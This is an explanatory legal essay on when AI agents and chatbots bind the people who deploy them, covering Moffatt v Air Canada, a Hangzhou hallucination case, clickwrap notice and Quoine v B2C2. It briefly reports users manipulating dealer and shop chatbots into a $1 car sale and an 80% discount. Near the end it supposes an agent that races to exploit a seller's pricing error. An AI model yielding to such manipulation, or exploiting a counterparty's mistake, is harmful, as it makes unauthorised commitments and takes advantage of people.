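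Oliver, another writer whom Gilbert + Tobin discuss, suggests a simpler version, which treats deploying an AI program as an "open offer" to contract on whatever terms the program proposes. Courts would then not need to work out what the program believed or intended, which Oliver expects to be difficult and expensive. The obvious objection is that this seems to bind the user to whatever the program agrees to, and the workshop set a cap precisely because it did not want to make such an offer. Oliver would have to answer that offers depend on outward conduct, and the merchant could see only the deployment. That works for an undisclosed cap, but it doesn't explain why every seller should read the use of a purchasing agent as an offer without limits.

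Changing a few facts about the $14,000 order shows where the accounts diverge:

| What the merchant knows | Tool | Borrowed agency rules | Risk on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop paid for earlier orders of a similar size | Workshop pays | Workshop pays, because of apparent authority | Workshop pays |
| Nothing except an ordinary-looking first order | Workshop pays | Workshop may well escape | Workshop pays if a reasonable merchant would have taken the order as genuine |
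| The workshop's cap is $10,000 | The order is still the workshop's act, but mistake may release it | Workshop does not pay | Workshop does not pay |

Most business between regular trading partners falls in the top row, so the choice of theory will often make no difference. It matters most when strangers deal with each other, and AI agents that search the whole web for a seller could make that much more common.

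### Two chatbots that offered money

The few decisions on conversational AI concern statements to customers rather than purchases, and two of them seem at first to conflict.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a dispute over incorrect information from an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to a grandmother's funeral in Ontario. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the refund within days and spent months corresponding with the airline, which admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

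The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong that requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The airline also cited its tariff but did not supply the relevant part, so the tribunal found that the airline had not proved a contractual defence.

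In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a careless statement by the airline's chatbot. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the airline's refund policy, although people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot bound its company to a promise. Moffatt received much the same amount as if the airline had been held to a promise, because the damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. But a customer who read the same reply and then decided not to fly would have had no comparable loss to claim.

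Air Canada argued in its defence that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline, because principals are generally liable for misstatements that their agents make with actual or apparent authority.

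The Chinese case began on 29 June 2025, when a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a college. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it generated an assurance that the campus was real and a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. It later suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

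The ruling almost certainly dates from December 2025, although Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG puts it in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites the court's notice of 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. The judgment was not public when they wrote in February, so accounts of its reasoning come from the court's statements and the press.

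A Chinese legal newspaper gives four reasons for the court's refusal to enforce the promise, in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026):

1. AI has no legal personality, so it can't form a legal intention of its own or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
3. Ordinary social attitudes and business habits gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise.
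4. Nothing showed that the company had outwardly indicated a willingness to be bound by what the model generated.

The court's second reason implies that a company in China can sometimes be bound by its chatbot, although the first reason, read alone, might suggest that it never is. For example, a shop that programs a chatbot to offer customers a 10% discount is using it to communicate the shop's own intention. The last two reasons closely resemble the test for apparent authority, which requires an outward sign from the principal and a reasonable belief on the other side. So the court examined the facts that an agency lawyer would look for, even though it rejected the idea that an AI agent is a legal agent.

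Liang's separate claim for harm caused by the false information also failed. The court required proof of fault, but the company had displayed prominent warnings and used standard techniques to improve accuracy, including having the model retrieve source material before answering. Liang also had no evidence of loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

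Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia too, since negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance and loss. How Air Canada would have fared in Hangzhou is less certain. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it would have struggled to prove it had taken the precautions that protected the Chinese company. Its chatbot also answered questions about the airline's fares on its own site, where customers have good reason to expect the company to know the answer. Lawyers interviewed for a later report in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) noted that Liang had used a general-purpose app rather than a more accurate industry-specific tool.

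The outcomes are therefore compatible, and much of the difference comes from what each company held its system out to do. Air Canada offered its chatbot as a source of information about the airline, whereas the Chinese company offered a program that answers questions about almost anything and told users in a notice to check the content carefully.

The two decisions differ on how much checking customers should do. The tribunal saw no reason for Moffatt to have to compare one part of the airline's website with another. Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou court, commented that the public should never simply trust generative AI and should verify what it produces. This difference might matter if an airline put a similar warning above its chatbot. The warning would make reliance less reasonable, but a company that invites customers to ask about its prices can't easily expect them to ignore the answers.

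### What English law has and has not settled

England has no decided case like *Moffatt*. The closest equivalent is a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce has government support, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its statements do not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find this one persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

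The taskforce concluded that AI has no legal personality in English law. This also rules out vicarious liability for an AI's actions, because that doctrine makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee is a person who could be liable too. The employer can still be liable if a human employee misuses AI. Mishcon de Reya add that some duties can't be passed on. For example, a hospital that must treat patients safely may be liable for harm its AI causes even if it was not careless in using the AI.

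Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce, when considering false statements by chatbots, found no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. A company may be liable if it holds out a chatbot as communicating for it, or expressly or impliedly represents that the chatbot's statements are correct. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) refers to statements that a person has "adopted, authorised or held out" as their own. These terms closely match ratification, actual authority and apparent authority in agency law. English law may therefore reach similar results without calling the software an agent.

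Holding out has limits. Gilbert + Tobin describe a user who got an American car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car and to call the deal legally binding. The dealer had put the chatbot on its site to talk to customers, but no reasonable customer would believe it had permission to sell a car for a dollar, least of all a customer who had steered it into doing so.

The other incident is harder to decide. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues that courts should use established rules about agents to hold businesses responsible for their chatbots. It cites a February 2026 post on a British legal advice forum about a chatbot that created an 80% discount and offered it to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. Shops sometimes give large discounts, and many let their chatbots hand out codes. A customer who asked whether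 there was an offer and received a working code could therefore fairly argue that the shop had held the chatbot out as able to give one. That argument would be much weaker if the customer had spent an hour coaxing the code out of the chatbot.

The taskforce's work does not settle whether such an order forms a contract. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the consultation on the draft did not cover contract formation. An English court faced with the shop's discount or the workshop's $14,000 order would still have to decide how far the rules on authority apply to software.

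## How the counterparty's consent is given and limited

The rules on authority decide only whether an AI agent binds the person who deployed it. In most private dealings, the counterparty owes nothing unless they assent, which means outwardly agreeing to terms, as a reasonable observer would understand it. A shopper who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has assented. It is less clear what the shopper has agreed to when an AI agent clicks for them, or when the company leaves later decisions to its own AI.

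### Agreeing to deal with a machine

Section 5 of UETA requires the parties to agree to deal electronically, but they don't have to sign that agreement. A court can infer it from the circumstances, including the parties' conduct. In one of the drafters' examples, Joe hands out a business card with his work email address. People who take the card can reasonably infer that he has agreed to deal with them by email on business matters, though not necessarily on anything else.

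Consent to deal electronically covers the medium and not much more. A customer who types questions to a shop has given that consent whether a human assistant or a language model answers.

Section 5 also lets someone who has dealt electronically once refuse to do so the next time, and they can't give up that right by contract. The drafters added that notices and other steps under an existing contract are part of a single transaction. So a customer can insist on placing the next order by phone, but probably can't use section 5 to object when the shop's software handles a complaint about the previous order.

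Under section 14(2), a person's click can form a contract with an electronic agent if the person was free to refuse and knew, or had reason to know, that the click would complete the transaction. The drafters give the example of a website with an "I agree" button whose opening screen limits visitors to personal use of the site's information. A visitor who clicks, downloads the information and uses it for something else has broken a contract. The owner can prove the agreement by showing that the conditions were visible and that nobody could reach the information without clicking.

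A button marked "Close" that secretly placed an order would fail this test, because the visitor would have no reason to know what it did. Even when a click passes the test, the terms of the contract depend on what the customer had notice of.

### Terms that come too late

The classic English authority on notice given by a machine is the Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (decided 1970, reported 1971). In 1964 Francis Thornton drove up to an automatic car park. A sign outside gave the charges and said "All cars parked at owner's risk". A machine issued him a ticket, and small print on it referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuring its customers. When Thornton came back for his car, he was badly hurt in an accident. The trial judge held him and the company equally to blame.

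The company relied on its conditions and lost. Lord Denning said that in the old railway cases, a passenger could in theory read the ticket, object and ask for a refund. He admitted this was a fiction, since anyone who stopped to read would miss the train, but a customer dealing with a machine could not do it even in theory. The customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", but is still committed. On Lord Denning's analysis, the sign was the offer and Thornton accepted it by driving up, so the ticket came too late to add any conditions.

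The other two judges left open exactly when the contract was made. Lord Justice Megaw decided the case on notice, holding that the company had to draw attention to such an unusual condition before or when the customer contracted. The company first tried to do so when a driver could hardly withdraw. Megaw noted that customers who left their cars to look for the notices would have blocked the entrance.

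The more rights a term takes away from the counterparty, the more notice it requires. Lord Denning thought the company could give enough notice of its exclusion clause only by something as startling as red ink and a pointing red hand.

A business that shows its terms before a transaction is in a much better position to enforce them. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (2026), which Proskauer describes, a federal court in Indiana sent a scam victim's claim against a Bitcoin ATM operator to arbitration. The victim had accepted the terms on the machine's screen before completing the transactions.

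For websites, American courts ask whether the page gave a reasonable user adequate notice of the terms and whether the user did something to show agreement. Small differences in design can decide the case. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that a divided Eleventh Circuit panel released a consumer from an arbitration agreement because the link to the terms was not conspicuous enough, while the Sixth Circuit held another consumer to one. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), a Pennsylvania federal court reached different results for users of the same company because they had seen different screens. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* describes a case in which xAI's terms did not bind a user, even though the court thought that someone who opened an optional account with the company's chatbot and used it repeatedly should expect terms to apply.

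### When the agent does the clicking

All of these decisions depend on what a person could see. Suppose Leila, whose agent bought the coffee machine, now asks it to buy a pack of water filters. The agent opens a shop's checkout page, where a line above the "Place order" button links to the terms, and clicks the button. The terms include an arbitration clause and a clause that repeats the order every month. Leila saw neither the page nor the terms. The English law firm Cripps points out in *Artificial acceptance* (2026) that the AI might not ask its user before accepting.

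No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to address whether a user in Leila's position is bound. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, explains why the answer isn't obvious. In an ordinary online purchase, one person sees the terms and clicks. Here the possible acts of assent include Leila's instruction, her settings, the agent's click and the payment, and they don't all prove the same thing. Her instruction, for example, shows that she wanted filters but not that she agreed to arbitrate.

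The nearest precedents concern web crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Mondaq's *Spiders Have to Play by the Rules* describes a 2005 dispute in which a company called Cairo said none of its staff knew that a website's terms required lawsuits to be filed in Chicago. The California court applied ordinary contract law and held Cairo to that requirement, reasoning that its repeated automated visits were enough to treat it as knowing the terms.

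Two years later, the Internet Archive made a similar argument about the crawler that copies pages for its public archive, the Wayback Machine. Suzanne Shell demanded $5,000 on her website for each page copied, and she calculated that the Archive owed her $100,000, according to Stanford CIS (2007), an internet law centre. The Archive replied that no human had seen her terms. internetcases' *Case against Internet Archive and Brewster Kahle proceeds in Colorado federal court* reports that the court refused to dismiss the contract claim on that ground. But the court decided only that the claim could go forward, and the parties settled before it ruled on whether there was a contract.

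These cases make it harder to argue that terms don't count because only software encountered them. But they involved organisations that ran crawlers as part of their work, whereas Leila bought one pack of filters.

An Irish case has a similar limit. In *Ryanair v Vola* (2019), a Romanian travel agency denied that it had agreed to have disputes heard in Ireland, partly because the airline's own system ticked the box accepting the terms. A&L Goodbody's *High Court confirms enforceability of jurisdiction clause agreed electronically by "click-wrapping"* (2019) explains that the judge found there was an agreement because the site gave adequate notice of the terms before the click, made the full text available and made clear that clicking meant agreeing. But she relied on an EU rule for businesses that know, or ought to know, how contracts are usually made in their trade. Online travel agencies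 know how airline websites work, but consumers may not.

Leila's shop could fall back on agency law. If she had sent her brother to buy the filters, what he learned on the errand would normally count as her knowledge. Vedder's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* describes a court that used principal-agent reasoning to hold a child to an arbitration clause the parents had accepted for a Roblox account. A court could extend that rule to software by analogy. More simply, it could treat the AI agent as Leila's tool and find that she was shown any page the agent was shown.

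The fairest test is probably whether the page would have bound a person who clicked the same button. If it would, the shop has done what the law normally requires, and Leila shouldn't escape a routine clause by sending software. If the link was too faint for a person to notice, the shop shouldn't benefit from the software's ability to read it. Under this test, an American court would probably enforce the arbitration clause if the page was clear. In England, the clause would not bind Leila even if the page was clear, because consumer arbitration clauses are automatically unfair for claims of £5,000 or less.

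The monthly renewal is harder for the shop to defend. Leila asked for one pack, and few people expect a pack of filters to come with a subscription. Under the reasoning in *Thornton*, the shop would have to do more to point the term out, perhaps by requiring the agent to get Leila's own confirmation.

Leila could also plead unconscionability, a doctrine that lets American courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Courts usually look at both how the agreement came about and what it says. Patel expects the argument about process to be stronger than in ordinary online cases. The standard answer in those cases is that the customer had a chance to read the terms and went ahead, but Leila never visited the page. The shop will reply that she chose not to, and that her agent could have summarised the terms for her in seconds. Patel accepts that having software agree to the terms doesn't make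 them any harsher.

### Terms written for software

Virginia's version of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act directly addresses notice to software. The act covers software licences, access to databases and similar deals. *Electronic Contracts* calls it a failed attempt at a uniform law, since only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Virginia's statute wouldn't apply to Leila's filters, but it could if her agent subscribed to a recipe database.

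Under the Code of Virginia's *Legal recognition of electronic record and authentication; use of electronic agents* (2000), a person who selects an electronic agent to make agreements is bound by what it does, even if nobody reviews its actions. The Code's *Opportunity to review* (2004) adds a safeguard by treating software as having had a chance to review a term only if a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could have reacted to it.

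That test was demanding when most programs could handle only the formats their programmers had planned for. A crawler in 2000, for example, could copy a licence written in ordinary English but couldn't act on its terms. Agents built on language models can read almost any text, so the test now protects their users much less. The statute doesn't specify whether a reasonably configured agent must stop and tell its user about a serious term, but a court could restore some of that protection by holding that it must.

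Under the code's *Formation and Terms* (2000), a condition that a person gives to a machine is not part of the contract if the person had reason to know the machine couldn't react to it. For example, a customer who types "I accept only if you waive the late fee" into a box for delivery notes doesn't add that condition to the contract, but might well do so by sending the same words to a chatbot that can negotiate.

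A shop could show a term to an agent but hide it from a person looking at the page by putting it in white text on a white background or in the page's code. The definition of "conspicuous" in Virginia's *General Provisions* (2000) comes close to allowing this, because a term meant for software need only be in a form that software can take into account. For mass-market licences, however, the statute excludes terms unless the customer can view them both before and after agreeing. UETA also makes an electronic record unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevented them from storing or printing it.

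Terms can be machine-readable without being hidden from people. For example, two companies might agree to exchange their conditions as data files that staff at either company can open. The fact that a term was hidden from the person it would bind is a much better reason to refuse to enforce it than its format.

### When the seller doesn't know the buyer is using AI

The filter shop may not know that an AI agent placed Leila's order. It has still agreed to sell, because it set up a checkout that accepts orders from anyone who completes it, and its contract is with Leila. Similarly, under the common law, a seller is usually bound even if the buyer sends a person who never mentions acting for anybody else.

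The position changes if the agent or its user lies. A false statement of fact that persuades someone to make a contract is a misrepresentation, and it generally lets them cancel the contract. Silence doesn't usually count as a statement, but an agent makes one if it ticks a box marked "I am not a robot" or answers "yes" when a salesperson asks whether they are talking to a human.

Whether the counterparty has consented is harder to decide when software poses as an ordinary visitor. In the Irish High Court's *Ryanair DAC v SC Vola.Ro Srl* (2021), a later ruling in the travel agency dispute, the judge recorded Ryanair's allegation that automated software used its website by "mimicking an actual customer". The ruling concerned which documents the parties had to disclose, so the judge didn't decide whether the allegation was true or what would follow if it was.

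The seller must also show that the falsehood influenced its decision. A concert promoter that limits sales to humans to keep out bulk-buying bots could easily explain why it cared whether a human or an AI agent placed the order, but a shop selling filters at the list price would struggle to do so. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) suggests that websites should require AI agents to identify themselves. If such a rule binds the user, an agent that doesn't identify itself breaks it, and the rule is also evidence that the seller cared. Other law determines whether a website can exclude AI agents entirely.

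Some statutes restrict companies from hiding that a customer is dealing with AI. California prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a sale. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Neither statute expressly invalidates a contract made in breach of it, so a customer who wants to cancel would usually have to rely on contract or consumer law.

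### Agreeing in advance to whatever an AI decides

Suppose a mobile phone company's terms include the sentence "Our AI system may adjust your charges and allowances, and you accept its decisions." A customer ticks a box to accept the terms, and three months later the system doubles the monthly fee.

The company will say that the customer agreed to this. Contract law holds people to standard terms they never read, within limits. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn argued in 1960 that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few points discussed and gives only blanket assent to the rest. In his view, blanket assent does not cover unreasonable terms or terms that defeat the main bargain. The monthly fee is probably the only term the phone customer looked at.

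UETA's drafters were also sceptical of consent buried in a form. In their example, a buyer who has never dealt with the seller electronically signs a paper form, and fine print on page 3 says the buyer agrees to receive all notices electronically. The drafters doubted that a court would find the buyer had really agreed to this.

European law is stricter. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that irrevocably bind consumers to conditions they had no real chance to learn about beforehand, and those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The phone company's sentence seems to do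 both. Courts don't generally review whether a clearly stated price is fair, but the company would struggle to argue that it had clearly stated a price its software had not yet chosen. It would have a better case if the contract gave reasons for changes, required notice and let customers leave without a penalty.

The United States has no general equivalent, so American customers rely more on the doctrine of unconscionability and on the duty to use contractual discretion in good faith. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms making users solely responsible for an AI agent's purchases may be open to challenge as unconscionable.

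These rules rest on the argument that agreement justifies holding people to a bargain largely because they could weigh what they were giving up. If the other side's AI may decide anything at all, they have nothing definite to weigh, so their agreement does little to justify holding them to what it decides.

People often validly agree to outcomes they can't foresee. A borrower with a variable-rate mortgage can't know the interest rate in ten years, but if the contract ties the rate to a published index, the borrower can check each change and challenge a wrong one. A phone company could use AI in the same way, for example to work out which customers qualify for a refund under a published rule about lost service. A customer may not be able to predict the result but can still show that it is wrong. If the contract says only "You accept its decisions", the customer has no standard to check a decision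 against.

Most unfair-terms rules protect only consumers. A café owner who signs up for a business phone plan may therefore be bound by a term that a court would refuse to enforce against a consumer with a personal plan.

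## When a party can escape what its AI agent agreed

A contract may fail because of a mistake even when an AI agent's order counts as its user's act and the other side has accepted it. Suppose a hotel's purchasing software orders 4,000 towels instead of 400. If the supplier's sales manager realises what has happened and rushes the order through, a common-law court will normally refuse to hold the hotel to it. If the manager notices nothing odd, the hotel will usually have to pay.

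Under the rule of unilateral mistake, whether a party can escape a contract depends on what the other side knew. The rule is fairly easy to apply when a person reads the order, but when software accepts an order overnight, nobody knows about it until later. The leading decision on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency that two programs traded at about 250 times the market price.

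### How a password change led to 13 strange trades

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an online exchange where users traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. One of its programs placed these offers using prices it collected from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to that program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine received no warning, because the alert for such failures was switched off. Over the next six days, trading used up the orders that remained.

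The exchange's software used those orders to value the accounts of customers who traded with borrowed funds. Two of these customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few sellers left on 19 April, the software calculated that the two might be unable to repay their loans, and it automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

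By then the best price came from B2C2, an English trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had also set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software could keep running if it had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 sold 309.25 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades. The buyers had far less than that. One of them, Pulsar, held about 13.5 bitcoin, and the exchange had no check to stop Pulsar from spending more. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account, and B2C2 sued.

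### Why the exchange had no right to reverse the trades

Quoine was able to undo the trades because it ran the database that recorded everyone's balances, but whether it had the right to do so depended on its contract with B2C2. Under the contract, once Quoine had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this restricted only its customers. The court held that it restricted Quoine too, and refused to imply an exception for technical failures because the exception would have contradicted the clause.

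Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The statement warned that Quoine might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The court held that this warning had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that their terms had changed, and the statement looked like a mere summary of risks. Quoine's terms allowed it to make changes "with or without providing notice", but they also treated continued use as acceptance, which made sense only if users could find out what had changed.

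Four of the five judges added that the warning would not have helped Quoine. In their view, it covered cases in which Quoine's system produced a price the customer had not intended, and B2C2's software had quoted the price that Boonen set. Quoine's wider reading would have let an exchange review other people's bargains and cancel any it found unreasonable.

Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades themselves were invalid. This was awkward because the sales were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, and the mistake was the customers'. The majority assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on that mistake.

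### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Singapore law recognises two kinds of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a contract can be voidable, meaning it stands until a party has it set aside, but only if the other side at least should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. English law probably does not recognise the second kind.

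The majority first held that the common-law rule did not cover Pulsar and Tomita's mistake. They had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and that assumption concerned the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. The judges relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer and then refused them because he had wanted old ones. Under that case, a buyer who merely believes the oats are old must take them, even if the seller can see the mistake. The buyer can escape the contract only if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats.

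The judges left open whether equity could help with a mistaken assumption, so they also considered what B2C2 knew. No one there knew about the trades as they happened. But both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The majority therefore looked to the person who had determined the output. They asked whether Boonen, when he programmed the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

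The relevant period for a party's knowledge runs from the programming until the contract is formed. If a trader writes a program innocently, later learns that a fault elsewhere is producing absurd prices, and leaves the program running to profit from them, that knowledge would count against the trader.

Quoine had proposed a different test, under which the court would imagine the traders meeting in person on an exchange floor and ask what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing whether they would make a contract or on what terms, and had not bargained for a chance to review the result.

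B2C2 won on the majority's test. Boonen knew that the exchange might run out of orders but thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at his fallback price. He chose that price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trial judge thought this opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. Boonen could have known of the mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's failed program. His email showed only what he realised the next morning.

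Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, but the judge did not order it to hand over the bitcoin. Its price had risen so much by the time of the trial that he thought such an order would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the case as an international judge, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. He agreed that the common-law rule did not apply, but in equity he would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader could only have thought something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2's own email confirmed. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," and that people who use them do not accept every obvious malfunction.

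His main criticism was that the majority's test ignores the state of the market, which usually reveals a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound in a trade that sells by the piece, a buyer who knows the trade will spot the mistake. Boonen had programmed his software by June 2016, about ten months before the trades, and could not have known what ether would cost the following April. A price of ten bitcoin for one ether was absurd on 19 April only because everyone else was charging 0.04.

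The majority's best answer is that traders can agree on their own rules for reversing bad trades. Lord Mance replied that parties could also have dealt in advance with many of the problems that led courts to develop the law of mistake, misrepresentation and duress. *Algorithmic Contracts*, Fu's student article on the case, adds that users of an exchange rarely have any say over its standard terms. That point did not excuse Quoine, which had written the terms itself, but it would matter if a customer's own program had failed.

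It also helped the majority that Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the company. Fu reports an objection by the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik that teams usually write such programs on other people's instructions and many traders buy them ready-made. A trader's knowledge of a mistake can hardly depend on what a stranger at a software company was thinking. But the majority referred to "the programmer or the person running the algorithm", which would let a later court look at whoever chose the trading limits.

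Lord Mance's approach is harder to defend once the buyer has resold what it bought. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. He dealt with this by treating the contracts as voidable, so that a court could refuse to set them aside if doing so would harm an innocent third party. Nobody in the case had argued that B2C2's resales were a reason to refuse, but resales often would be one in a faster market, where a program might resell everything within a second.

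### When the programmer could not have foreseen the price

The majority's reasoning depends on tracing a price back to someone's decision. The trial judge had already noted that the law would need to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose B2C2 had used a system that learned from experience and was rewarded for each profitable trade, and after several weeks it had learned that it could sell an ether for 10 bitcoin when the exchange was nearly empty. Nobody at B2C2 chose that price or knew the system would offer it. If a court asked whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, the answer would almost certainly be no, because the programmer did not know about the offer. The less the company understood its software, the safer it would then be from a claim of mistake.

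Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, identifies this as a gap in Singapore law and warns that companies could exploit it. He concentrates on systems that keep learning after they go into use, and treats a network that has stopped learning as deterministic. This distinction is less helpful for AI agents built on language models, because many of them run on a fixed model but choose their words partly at random. The same instruction can therefore produce different orders on different days. The difficulty for the law of mistake is the same whenever no person could have predicted the particular order.

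Courts could adapt the majority's test. The majority said that a programmer need not foresee the exact mistake, only the type. A developer who trains a system to profit from nearly empty markets, and sets no upper limit on its prices, arguably should know that it will sometimes profit when other people's systems break down. The relevant period runs until the contract is formed, so a court could also consider what the staff monitoring the system knew. If they receive an alert about a bizarre price and do nothing, the company knows of it. If the company deliberately avoids looking at its alerts, Singapore courts can treat this wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

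An AI agent's records might also affect whether its user can enforce a deal. Suppose a buyer's agent writes in its log, "The seller has probably left out a zero, so order before the price changes." A human buyer with the same belief could not enforce the sale. Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learned on the job, so if a court borrowed that rule, the log could count against the user. A court that regarded the agent as a tool might instead treat the log as an instrument reading that nobody had checked.

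Lord Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw. A court would only have to decide whether a reasonable trader who saw the trade would recognise it as an error. This is a good reason to prefer his approach for learning systems, even if the majority was right about Boonen.

### The *Quoine* trades under the Model Law

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting contains an optional rule for such cases. Even when article 7 attributes a system's action to a party, article 8 prevents the other party from relying on it if two conditions are met:

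1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The first condition prevents users from escaping an agreement merely because they personally were surprised. The second protects a counterparty who had no reason to suspect a problem. The article covers both learning and deterministic systems, and applies whether the cause is a programming error, a transmission error or interference by an outsider. It does not cover a person's own typing errors. Countries can leave the article out, because some drafters feared a special rule would interfere with national contract law.

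If article 8 had applied to the *Quoine* trades, Pulsar and Tomita would have had a good case on the first condition. They knew that the exchange might buy ether for them at the best available price, and B2C2 could argue that such an order means accepting whatever price is available. But the trial judge could "well understand" why an ordinary trader would never expect a price so far from the market price. A purchase at 250 times the going rate also fits UNCITRAL's guide, which describes an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract, or to insist on fundamentally different terms, if it had known.

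The second condition raises the question that divided the judges. According to the guide, it depends on what B2C2 actually knew or what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. If that person is a trader who is asleep while the software runs, B2C2 had no reason to know of the error, and the trades stand. If that person is a trader who can see the trades and the market, the error was obvious. The second reading seems better, because under the first the article would rarely apply to fully automated trades. The guide also links the two conditions to fair dealing, which B2C2 would struggle to invoke after its email.

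B2C2 would be left to argue that the parties had agreed otherwise, as article 8 allows. The exchange's terms made every filled order irreversible, and the guide encourages parties to settle such risks in their own rules. A court could answer that the clause only stopped people from cancelling valid trades. The majority in *Quoine* considered the law of mistake in detail despite the clause, which suggests they did not think it settled the matter.

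Article 8 would still have made the case easier for Quoine, because it does not require unconscionable conduct by B2C2 or a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine's common-law argument failed because its mistake was not about a term.

### The American rule for individuals

Section 10 of UETA contains a narrower right to escape. The Arizona Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Someone could use this rule if they typed 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and the order went through without a confirmation page.

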